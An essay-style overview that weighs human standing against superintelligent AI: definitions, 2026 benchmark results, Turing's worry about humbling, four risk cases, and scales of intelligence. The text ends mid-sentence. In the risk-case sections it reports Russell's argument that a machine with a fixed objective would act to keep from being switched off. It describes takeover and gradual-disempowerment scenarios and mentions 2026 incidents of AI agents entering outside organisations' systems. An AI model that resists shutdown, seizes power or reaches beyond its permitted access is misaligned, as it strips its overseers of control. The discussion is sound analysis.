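# Human standing relative to superintelligent AI

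## What it means for a machine to outperform people

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually a machine, that far outperforms human beings at nearly all mental work. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks, in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), traces the idea to Alan Turing in 1951 and to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. Much of the discussion since then concerns machines that might attack or trample people. Even if the machines mean no harm and are simply better at solving problems, it is unclear whether people would go on running their own affairs, whether anyone would owe them less than before, and whether it would still make sense for a person to spend ten years on a theorem. Answering these questions requires asking what "better" means, because a machine can outperform people in several different senses.

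### Bostrom's definition

Discussions usually start with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) remark that on this view "super" intelligence is just more of what people already have. Almost every phrase in the definition needs explaining.

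"Greatly exceeds" sets only a rough margin. A machine that beat the best people narrowly, or only on most days, would not qualify. Bostrom gives no figure, and it is hard to see what figure he could give, since leads in chess and diplomacy have no obvious common unit. Some tasks allow no lead. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even the best possible machine could only match them.

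"Virtually all domains" is the more demanding condition. It excludes machines like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, the Google program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. Erler and Müller use Bostrom's term "domain-specific" superintelligence for such systems, which far surpass people within a narrow field and are of no use outside it. It is unclear how many exceptions the word "virtually" allows, but an older definition gives some idea of the breadth Bostrom had in mind. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) asked for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", expressly including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It is much less clear how examiners would mark wisdom than how they would mark a proof.

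"Cognitive performance" refers to what a system achieves. In both texts, Bostrom leaves open whether the system is conscious and what it is made of, so a computer network or a mass of cultured brain tissue could qualify. In 2014 he set consciousness aside because he wanted to study the causes and consequences of superintelligence, though he granted that consciousness might matter greatly for some moral questions. A machine could therefore meet his definition while nobody knew whether it had any experiences. That uncertainty is harmless in a forecast, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know what people and machines would owe each other.

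### Better than whom?

The 2014 wording compares the machine with "humans" without specifying which. The average person is the easiest standard to beat, and a machine that met only that standard in every field would still be worse than surgeons at surgery and translators at translation. The 1998 wording sets the standard at the best human brains, which is far stricter than it may sound. Nobody is the best at more than one or two things, so a machine that only equalled the leading specialist in each field would have a wider range of expertise than any person has ever had.

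Outperforming humanity working together is a harder standard still. People divide labour, correct one another and write things down, which makes the group far more capable than any of its members. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of one of Bostrom's chapters for an online reading group, describes his ordering of the levels, in which machine intelligence passes the human level, later matches all of human civilization in a single system, and only after that becomes "strong superintelligence". So a machine could outthink every individual alive and still be less capable than the species, and the gap between those two levels may be large.

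Companies and scientific communities already do things that no individual can do, which raises the question of whether such groups are superintelligences. In 1998 Bostrom denied that they were, arguing that they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does. His example was that you cannot have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he accepted that a group could in principle be superintelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, according to the reference entry *Collective superintelligence*, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". A quality superintelligence can do intellectual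 tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. The reading group's summary compares the three forms to the ways one baker can be better than another, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

### The complaint that nobody has defined intelligence

Wilks calls Bostrom's definition of superintelligence vague, says Bostrom concedes this, and complains that the book contains no philosophical analysis of the concept it is named after. He argues that speed alone is not enough, because very fast calculators have existed for decades and no one considers them intelligent. He argues that quantity of knowledge is not enough either. On his reading, Bostrom holds that Watson, the IBM program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, would become at least weakly superintelligent if its makers extended it to cover the Library of Congress. Wilks replies that Watson applied shallow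 search techniques to a fixed set of documents and understood none of them. He says it won largely because it could press the buzzer without waiting for a nerve signal to travel down an arm.

The more basic objection behind these examples is that Bostrom specifies how much more of some quality a superintelligence must have, and in how many fields, but not what that quality is.

The lack of an account of intelligence matters rather little for a plain comparison of performance. One can establish that a program plays better chess than any human being without a view about the nature of intelligence. The lack matters more when someone wants to draw conclusions beyond the result. Without such an account, it is hard to say whether a given set of tests covers "virtually all domains" or just the domains that are easy to test, or what a win in one field implies about the next. Watson's victory was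 good evidence of its ability to use a buzzer and search documents, but poor evidence of its ability to read. The concept still seems usable, but the evidence has to come field by field, with some attention to how the machine won.

### Rank, power and worth

Even a complete table of wins and losses between people and machines would show only how they rank, that is, who does better at cognitive tasks. Human standing can also mean power, which concerns whose choices determine what happens, or worth, which covers both what others owe a being and how that being may reasonably regard itself and what it does.

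A machine can outperform people at a task without having power over them or a moral claim on them. A pocket calculator does long division faster than its owner and with fewer mistakes, but the owner chooses the calculation, decides what to do with the answer, and can stop using the device at any time. An owner who throws it away may be wasteful but has not wronged it. Most owners presumably do not think less of themselves for having bought one. The calculator does make its owner unnecessary for one small task, though nobody has taken anything from them. As Erler and Müller point out, a calculator arguably does not improve anyone's mathematical ability; it relieves people of the need to do the reasoning.

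The example shows only that superiority in a single narrow field brings neither power nor worth. But planning, persuasion and strategy are also cognitive fields, and people have usually gained power over each other through them. In its summary of *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford Martin School attributes the dominant position of the human species to its cleverer brains, and warns that a machine with greater general intelligence could also become very powerful. If that is right, superior ability is more likely to bring power as it extends to more fields. The same may not be true of worth. Nobody owes a calculator anything, probably because it feels nothing and wants nothing, and teaching it history as well as arithmetic would not obviously change that.

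### Where the comparison stood in late 2026

Published tests measure how machines rank against people, usually in one field at a time. None of the prominent results of 2026 shows superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, but they show that machines now outperform people at some work most people would call difficult and still do poorly at some they would call easy.

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. About five years ago, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI gave the same school problems to a language model and to children aged nine to twelve. The children scored 60% and the model 55%. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced that agents running on an unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing mathematical problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved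 the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument, and two organisations with expertise in Lean endorsed it the next day. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) concludes that the leading AI systems are now superhuman at finding solutions to open problems.

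An open problem is one that all the world's mathematicians have so far failed to solve, so a machine that solves it has outperformed humanity as a whole on that question. But the reported results need qualification. Alpöge's proof was a joint effort with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news, in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), reports that he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The 372 solutions came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its agents. The Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), notes that the company has not revealed which problems the agents failed to solve, and that only 127 of the solutions come with code that guarantees their logical consistency.

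*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports a controlled test of AI systems on open mathematical problems. Announced successes, they write, are "a numerator without a denominator", and outsiders seldom learn what the attempts cost or how much human mathematicians helped. To try to avoid these gaps, they fixed the list of problems in advance. Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, picked 68 for their interest and difficulty from 652 problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Five AI systems then worked alone, with a budget of $300 per problem, and had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

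Three per cent is a failing mark in one sense, since it suggests that the successes so far do not yet add up to a machine that can work through a list of hard problems at a modest price. It does not show that people are ahead, because the human score was zero when Bloom drew up the list. That zero is also misleading, because the list excluded every problem people had already solved. A test made of open problems can show how far a machine goes beyond what people have done, but not how much of what people have done it could match.

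ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to a direct contest. It consists of small interactive puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must discover, with human players as the baseline. In July 2026 OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had settled a longstanding conjecture in mathematics, did badly on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the harness, the software that presents the game to a model and keeps track of its actions. With settings that let the model retain its earlier reasoning and compress a long record, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

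The same sensitivity affects the later scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September by the foundation that runs the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer. With a provider-specific harness, it reached 99.9%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, and the foundation found that it needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100%, again with a provider's adapter. It is debatable which harness makes for a fair comparison with people, since human players can use their own memories. ARC Prize also cautions that closed, predictable puzzles do not capture the open-endedness of the real world.

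AI looks much less capable in a test of household work that Laurente-Ticong describes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Nine language models each wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid robot, and the firm Artificial Analysis published the results on 25 November. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, including partial credit, and played a toy piano faultlessly. Most adults would easily do better than the models at laundry and loading a dishwasher. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher.

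It is less certain whether this counts against the machines' *cognitive* performance. Grasping was the persistent problem, and the controls may be partly to blame. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, engineers changed only the control software, and the same Astra model's success rate at standing three bottles upright rose from five in ten attempts to ten in ten.

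## Being surpassed and being attacked are different worries

In May 1951 Alan Turing gave a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, in which he defended the view that a computer with the right program could reasonably count as a brain. Near the end he discussed why so many people dislike the idea. A machine that could think might think more intelligently than people do, he said, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at the right moments, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

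Turing's supposition that people could switch the machines off whenever they liked removes the usual reasons for alarm, since nobody need come to harm and people still decide what happens. Only their rank has changed. Turing thought people would still mind this change, which concerns their worth, or at least the part of it that consists in how they regard themselves.

Turing put this feeling under "irrational arguments" against thinking machines, much as he had dismissed what he called the "heads in the sand" objection a year earlier. He seems right that disliking an idea is no evidence that it is false, but that does not make the dislike unreasonable. A patient's horror at a diagnosis has no bearing on whether it is correct, and the patient may still have every reason to be horrified.

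Turing went on to compare the machines with animals. He said hardly anyone disputes that pigs or rats could in theory supersede people one day. Nobody worries about it, he said, because people have lived beside these animals for so long without their becoming much more intelligent. He thought the machines were a closer prospect and, if they overtook people at all, would almost certainly do so within a thousand years.

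The comparison suggests that the worry about being surpassed has little to do with the rival being a machine. A sufficiently intelligent pig would humble people just as much, even if it had no hostility toward them. The comparison also suggests that people feel secure in their place mainly because their nearest rivals improve slowly, a reason that doesn't apply to a rival that improves quickly.

Turing did not entirely separate the two worries. He spoke of "danger and humiliation" together, and an animal that superseded people might replace them as well as outdo them. In his other radio talk of that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) told listeners of the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society* that they should expect machines to take control at some stage. So the obedient machines of the May talk were probably a supposition for the sake of argument, and they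 are useful as one whether or not anyone could build them.

### Four cases

Discussions of AI often conflate several prospects, including these four. A hostile machine tries to harm people. An indifferent machine harms people while pursuing something else. In gradual displacement, people give up their work and their decisions bit by bit, without any attacker. The fourth prospect, which is close to Turing's supposition, is a machine that is safe, obeys people and does everything better than they do. The table gives a rough judgment of what people stand to lose in each case.

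| Case | Safety | Power | Self-regard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile machine | Lost | Lost if the machine wins | No obvious loss |
| Indifferent machine | Lost where people are in the way | Lost if people cannot stop it | No obvious loss from the indifference itself |
| Gradual displacement | Kept at first, possibly lost later | Lost | At risk, as fewer people are needed |
| Safe, obedient machine | Kept | Kept by whoever gives the orders | At risk |

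### Hostile and indifferent machines

A hostile machine clearly threatens people's safety and power, but it is less clear why it should threaten their self-regard. People who lose a war to a better-armed invader have lost a great deal, but they have no particular reason to think less of their own minds. Machines could also attack people without having surpassed them, since a crude weapon that picked out human targets could kill a lot of people without being able to play chess.

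Many sceptics about AI risk have hostile machines in mind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) quotes two of them. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker complains that stories of AI catastrophe project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun says that AIs will not have destructive emotions unless people build them in. These are decent reasons to doubt that machines will hate anybody, but the danger that concerns Russell does not require hatred.

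Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described that danger in a 2008 essay, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He wrote that an AI might neither love nor hate you and still have a use for the atoms you are made of. Russell explains how such a machine could arise from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective. Because they cannot state everything they care about, a sufficiently capable machine achieves the stated objective at the expense of whatever they left out.

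Such a machine would also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve its objective while it is off. Russell quotes Turing's remark about the power switch and says that Turing did not put much faith in the switch. Russell thinks a superintelligent machine would already have thought of the switch and taken steps against it. This is a good objection to relying on the switch, but it does not address Turing's observation about what people would feel if the switch worked.

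Another passage of *Can Digital Computers Think?* complements Russell's argument. Turing said that a machine can do only what people order it to do, but that they need not know the consequences of their orders, just as someone who plants a seed need not understand germination. He meant this as a reason to credit machines with originality, but it is also a reason to be nervous about the orders people give.

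The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society for the sake of a goal would understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell replies that the machine might understand this perfectly well, but that these would not be problems by the standard of its objective. He compares it to a self-driving car, which does not start to refuse certain addresses as it becomes a better driver. His reply shows that great ability and indifference to people can go together, which the objection denied. It does not show how likely the combination is, which depends on how people build the machines. Russell thinks people should stop giving machines fixed objectives, and he calls the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable".

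In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered the computer systems of outside organisations without any evident ill will towards them.

Indifference alone does not seem to humble people. Earthquakes are indifferent to the people they kill, but the survivors do not feel outclassed. If an indifferent machine made people feel small, it would be because it had outwitted them, and an equally capable friendly machine would presumably have the same effect. What Russell calls the gorilla problem is a question about power, namely whether people could keep control of their future alongside either machine.

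### Displacement without an attacker

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) groups Yudkowsky's essay with the conventional accounts in which AI systems seize control rapidly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a sudden jump in what machines can do or a coordinated attempt by machines to gain power.

Economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Another reason, which is easier to overlook, is that these institutions cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have taken around 60% of it for over a century, so most economic activity consists of people producing things for other people. A state that lives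 on taxes from its citizens' work also has a reason to give them a say.

Suppose machines become better and cheaper at that work. Firms that insist on human oversight will tend to lose ground to firms that let machines decide. Training a human expert takes years, whereas anyone with enough computing power can copy a program. Employing people also brings minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, while machines bring few such costs. People who foresee this have less reason to spend years learning a skill, and employers have less reason to teach it, so the change comes sooner. Wages then stop being the main way people get money, and strikes and consumer choices lose much of their force.

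Earlier machines also replaced people at particular tasks, sometimes on a large scale, without disempowering people much. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different. Calculators did arithmetic, but people still had to work out when it was useful. AI systems increasingly do both, and if they come to do nearly all mental work, displaced workers may not have more complex jobs to move into.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes that could follow. In relative disempowerment, people remain prosperous, perhaps because they own capital or receive a basic income, but their share of economic influence keeps shrinking. Measured growth would be high, but eventually almost all economic activity might serve AI operations that no person had chosen or could understand. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally wealthy economy because AI systems outcompete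 them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

Nobody in this account needs to wish people harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and then to people who cannot afford to survive, and classifies the risk as unintentional. Many AI systems contribute to it, and no single agent causes it in one defining event. People watching for a dangerous machine would therefore find nothing. It is also unclear whose power anyone would turn off, or when.

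An obvious objection is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures reinforce each other. For example, a government might try to protect human jobs, but companies that gain by replacing workers would grow richer and could spend the money on influencing the government and public opinion. This shows why coordination would be difficult, but it doesn't show that coordination would fail. States have sometimes regulated rich industries that resisted.

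Much depends on the claim that institutions serve people largely because they need them. Many states provide for people who are too old or too ill to work, which suggests that law and ordinary sympathy also matter. But those people live among relatives and fellow voters whose work the state does need. Kulveit and colleagues say that dependence on human work is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That is fair, but it also means their claim can't be tested directly against history.

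The scenario also requires technical progress to continue. *Why do we need social singularity?*, which criticises this family of accounts, identifies uninterrupted progress as a shared assumption. If machines stopped improving while a large part of the work still required people, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

Even with these doubts, gradual displacement makes it hard to worry only about harm and dismiss being outdone as a matter of pride. In this scenario, people lose power, and perhaps eventually their lives, because machines outdo them.

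### A machine that is safe and better at everything

Suppose engineers have solved the safety problem. The machine does what people mean as well as what they say, harms nobody, and stays off when somebody switches it off. It also performs every mental task better than any person.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to guarantee that people keep their power. For example, a company could replace its whole staff with perfectly obedient machines, and the staff would be no better off than if they had lost their jobs to disobedient ones. To rule out gradual displacement, we must also assume that people in general, and not just the owners, keep deciding how to use the machines and share in what they produce.

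If the machine is better than people at everything, it is also better at deciding what they should ask it for. People could always overrule its advice, but they would usually do worse when they did, and they might get out of the habit. It is debatable whether someone who always takes excellent advice has lost any power. A patient who follows every recommendation of a good doctor can still refuse the next one, which seems to be worth something, but the patient would be in a weaker position if they could no longer understand the reasons for any recommendation.

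Even if all of this goes well too, and people are safe, well provided for and in charge, they are still left with roughly the worry Turing described.

His phrase "as a species" matters because most individuals' rank would change very little. Almost everyone already lives among people who are better than they are at almost everything they do. An ordinary chess player already knows that thousands of others could beat her. The difference would be that no human was the best at anything that takes thought. Whether that should trouble the ordinary player depends on how much of her self-regard rests on other people's achievements.

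She might have a more practical complaint. Good mathematicians are scarce, and the best of them cannot attend to everything, so a middling mathematician is useful even though others are better. But software can be copied onto every available computer, so a machine that surpassed her could also leave no one needing her. She could become obsolete in this way without being poor or in danger. This seems a different loss from humbled pride, and for many people it might be the greater one. Solving the safety problem would not restore her pride or make her needed again.

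### Whether people hold the worries apart

The four cases show that, in principle, either worry can arise without the other. The evidence is mixed on whether people separate the two.

Stories about AI distinguish the fear of being surpassed from the fear of being attacked. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's survey of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, identifies four hopes and pairs each with a fear. The hope of a life without work is paired with the fear of obsolescence, and the hope of dominating others with the help of AI with the fear of an uprising. Very long life is paired with the loss of one's identity, and the satisfaction of one's desires with alienation from other people. Only the fear of an uprising involves machines attacking people, while the other three concern machines that give people more or less what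 they wanted.

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people online, weighting the sample to represent the British public. The 85% who had heard of AI read one-sentence versions of the eight hopes and fears in random order and rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern. By that measure, 51% were concerned about obsolescence and 45% about the uprising. On a similar scale for likelihood, 35% thought obsolescence was likely and 30% thought the uprising was. The gap was wider for personal effects. Depending on age group, 33% to 40% expected obsolescence to affect them in their lifetimes, compared with 20% to 23% for the uprising.

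The wording does not support the conclusion that more people fear being outdone than fear an attack. The sentence for the uprising mentioned no violence, only that AI might enable computers to become "more powerful than us", so it measures fear of losing power at least as much as fear of harm. The sentence for obsolescence covered reliance on machines and the replacement of people in jobs, relationships and socialising, and Cave and colleagues acknowledge that through an oversight it overlapped with the one for alienation. Averages also cannot show whether the same people worried about both prospects.

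The respondents' own words are more suggestive. Asked how they would describe AI to a friend, one wrote "Computers doing things instead of people. I hate it", which doesn't suggest an attack. Another was afraid that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over". Most respondents already felt rather powerless, since 61.8% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and many blamed companies, governments and experts when explaining why.

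Experiments can get closer to causes. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with one of two robots. One was Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes, made to look like its engineer. The other was NAO, which has a human shape but is obviously a machine. Some participants heard that the new robots could outperform people at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. The rest heard only that the robots could do these things.

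Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how much robots in general threatened human jobs, resources and safety ("realistic threat") and how much they threatened human uniqueness and distinctiveness ("identity threat").

| Average rating (1–7) | Realistic threat | Identity threat |
|---|---|---|
| Android, outperforms people | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Android, no comparison given | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| NAO, outperforms people | 4.25 | 3.65 |
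| NAO, no comparison given | 4.49 | 3.74 |

News of superior ability raised both ratings for the android, by about 0.4 standard deviations each, but did not significantly change either rating for NAO. The effects are modest, and the interaction between appearance and ability accounted for about 2% of the variation in each rating.

These results are some evidence against the idea that superiority alone humbles people. The participants who saw NAO learned that robots could beat them at mental and physical tasks, but felt no more threatened than before. Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that people may regard a less humanlike robot as a functional device under human control. But the short video showed only four skills, which is far from superiority at everything, so the experiment tests only a weak version of what Turing had in mind.

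It does not separate the two worries very well either. Ratings of realistic and identity threat had a correlation of 0.65, so people who rated one highly usually rated the other highly too. Realistic threat also combines threats to safety with job loss, which needs no attacker. There is some evidence that the ratings measure different things, because realistic threat was more strongly associated with opposition to robotics research than identity threat was (the correlations with support for research were −0.45 and −0.30).

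A later experiment varied obedience instead of ability. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed American participants a video of robots described either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or as able only to follow them. Participants shown the autonomous robots saw robots in general as a greater threat both to jobs, resources and safety (a "realistic" threat) and to human identity. Both kinds of threat helped explain why those participants disliked robots more and opposed research on them, though realistic threat was often the stronger of the two.

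So a robot's obedience seems to reassure people about more than their safety. This is some evidence that people's self-regard depends partly on who is in control. It is compatible with Turing's claim, since an obedient machine might humble people less than a disobedient one and still humble them. A direct test would keep the robots harmless and obedient and vary only how much they outperformed people.

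Other research also finds that the two worries occur together. Francesco Ferrari and colleagues describe a study in which 900 Japanese respondents commented on videos of robots in everyday life. Many feared that people would use the robots for evil, and many feared for human relations and human identity. The researchers who ran the study identified a single factor, "repulsion", that covered both danger to humanity and changes to human identity. Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns over AI and found that one factor accounted for about half the variance in the answers. A person who is anxious about AI apparently tends to be anxious about several aspects of it. But worries that occur together can still be distinct, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

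Recent polling mostly concerns work. In *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*, Desmarais (2026) reports a King's College London survey of more than 4,500 people, which found that most people in the United Kingdom worry that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates. According to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, one in five expected AI to lead to civil unrest, which would come from people rather than machines, and two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if that slowed development. But the survey does not separate worry about losing a wage from worry about losing a role, so it is weak evidence about self-regard.

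The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, lists economic obsolescence and loss of dignity as concerns alongside human extinction. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A consensus on safety would address the concern about extinction but leave the concerns about obsolescence and dignity largely unresolved. Under the statement's terms, the public would have to settle those by deciding whether to support development.

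## Whether minds can be ranked on one scale

Turing's suggestion that people would feel humbled "as a species" assumes that minds can be ranked in some order, with people at the top for now. Many writers on superintelligence draw that order as a line, which makes it easy to imagine a machine far ahead of everybody. It is less obvious what distance along the line measures, or whether minds as different as a mouse's, a physicist's and a computer's can all be placed on it.

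### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known single scale of minds comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it in lectures and in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. He first draws a line for the range of intelligence people meet in everyday life, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He then draws a much longer line, with the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and nobody further to the right.

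Yudkowsky argues that differences in intelligence between people are tiny if one compares how brains are built. Einstein's brain has the same main parts as the village idiot's, including the hippocampus and the cerebellum, and the two may differ only by minor adjustments. Yudkowsky thinks the difference in design between the village idiot and a chimpanzee is far larger, and that a chimp couldn't tell the two men apart. He calls it "parochial" to see human differences as the whole range of intelligence, which he thinks people do because they deal socially only with other people.

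The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit and objected that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction and thought the right of the scale belonged to minds like a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet. He concedes that this is generalising from fictional evidence. Nobody has observed anything on the long right-hand part of the line, so its length reflects his expectation. He argues that human brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, and that they struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. This makes it plausible that much better minds are possible, but it doesn't show how much better they could be.

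Shared brain anatomy is weak evidence that two minds are close in intelligence. A mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the same reasoning would place it close to Einstein. Similar designs can also perform very differently. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, points out that runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

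AI Impacts argues that the human range is wide compared with the space below it. In a 1957 study of scientists, the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. Chess programs took roughly 40 years to improve from a rating of 1300 to the world champion's level of about 2800, and Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range.

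These figures are evidence against a forecast that some people draw from Yudkowsky's picture, that AI will pass from the village idiot to Einstein almost at once. But most of the well-documented cases are board games, as AI Impacts acknowledges, and AI seems to have progressed faster in mathematics. According to Mint, OpenAI's agents solved open problems only about five years after a language model did slightly worse than schoolchildren, which is much less than forty years but still too long to count as almost at once.

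The range of ability among people also doesn't show how hard it is to build a better mind. AI Impacts observes that breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person may have almost the same cognitive architecture as a living one. A companion article, *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects the inference that, because human brains are similar, human intelligence spans a narrow range.

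### What the line measures

Yudkowsky and Hofstadter could both be right, because they may have had different quantities in mind. Einstein probably belongs beside the village idiot if the line measures differences in brain design. If it measures ability in theoretical physics, he belongs far to the right, and the village idiot is at zero with the chimp and the mouse.

Even if people agreed on which quantity to measure, they could still disagree about how far apart minds are. Suppose the mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein have invented scores of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The gap between the last two is 900, ten times the gap between the chimp and the village idiot. If we replace each score with its logarithm, the three gaps become equal. Another rescaling would produce Yudkowsky's picture. The order is the same in every case, and order may be all that a claim about rank requires. But anyone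 who says that Einstein is "close" to the village idiot, or that a machine will be "far" beyond Einstein, also needs a unit.

### Chess ratings

Chess players have a unit that works. Under the Elo system, a player who stands *d* points below an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 400 points, the formula gives 1/11, or about 0.09. For 800 points it gives 1/101, or about 0.01, so the weaker player should expect one point in 101 games. AI Impacts puts the human range at about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for the world champion. Across that gap of 2,000 points, the beginner should expect one point in 100,001 games, which nobody is likely to check.

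A chess rating point has a definite meaning because the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. But it does not give a meaning to "twice as good at chess", let alone "twice as intelligent". The formula uses only differences, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction, but a player rated 2800 would no longer have double the rating of a player rated 1400. A player rated 120 points above an opponent should take about twice as many game points when they meet, but this ratio describes their expected results against each other, not how much chess ability each has.

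Eng​ine ratings are also hard to compare with human ratings, because engines are rated mostly on games against other engines, and people on games against other people. The games in each pool determine only the rating differences within that pool, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. Nobody doubts that an engine rated 3500 would beat a grandmaster rated 2800, but the 700-point difference is not a reliable measure of the gap between them unless enough games between engines and people connect the two pools.

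Even within one game, rating each player with a single number works only if results are reasonably consistent. If Ann usually beat Bob, Bob usually beat Carla and Carla usually beat Ann, no set of ratings could predict all three pairings. Such cycles are rare enough in chess for ratings to be useful, but mental life as a whole is probably less orderly.

### An IQ of 1,000

IQ looks like a more general unit. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, write that people remain competitors to an AI with an IQ of 200 but become "invisible" to one with an IQ of 1,000. They equate an IQ above 1,000 with a million times human problem-solving capacity, and conclude that people would be "computationally irrelevant" at that level.

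An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people. Psychologists usually set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (how widely scores spread) at 15. A score of 130 puts a person ahead of about 98% of the population. A score of 200 is nearly seven standard deviations above the average. On the usual bell curve, fewer than one person in ten billion would reach it, and fewer than ten billion people are alive today. A score of 1,000 is sixty standard deviations above the average, and its probability on the same curve is about one in 10^784, so no group of people could ever be large enough to calibrate a test at that level.

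The factor of a million has no better basis. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane do not derive it, and it cannot be derived from IQ points, because a person who scores 140 does not have twice the problem-solving capacity of a person who scores 70. They themselves say that IQ is a specific metric of testing capability and does not measure the whole of general intelligence. If problem-solving capacities simply added up, eight billion people would together have 8,000 times the machine's capacity, which would be reassuring. Presumably they do not add up like that, but then it is unclear what quantity the factor of a million refers to.

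People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is some reason to think IQ tests measure a general ability in people. This pattern may not hold for machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note that language models score above the human average on IQ tests, and say this clearly does not establish human-level general intelligence. At best, in their view, the tests track a wider set of abilities only in humans.

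### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, tried to build a scale that does not refer to people at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

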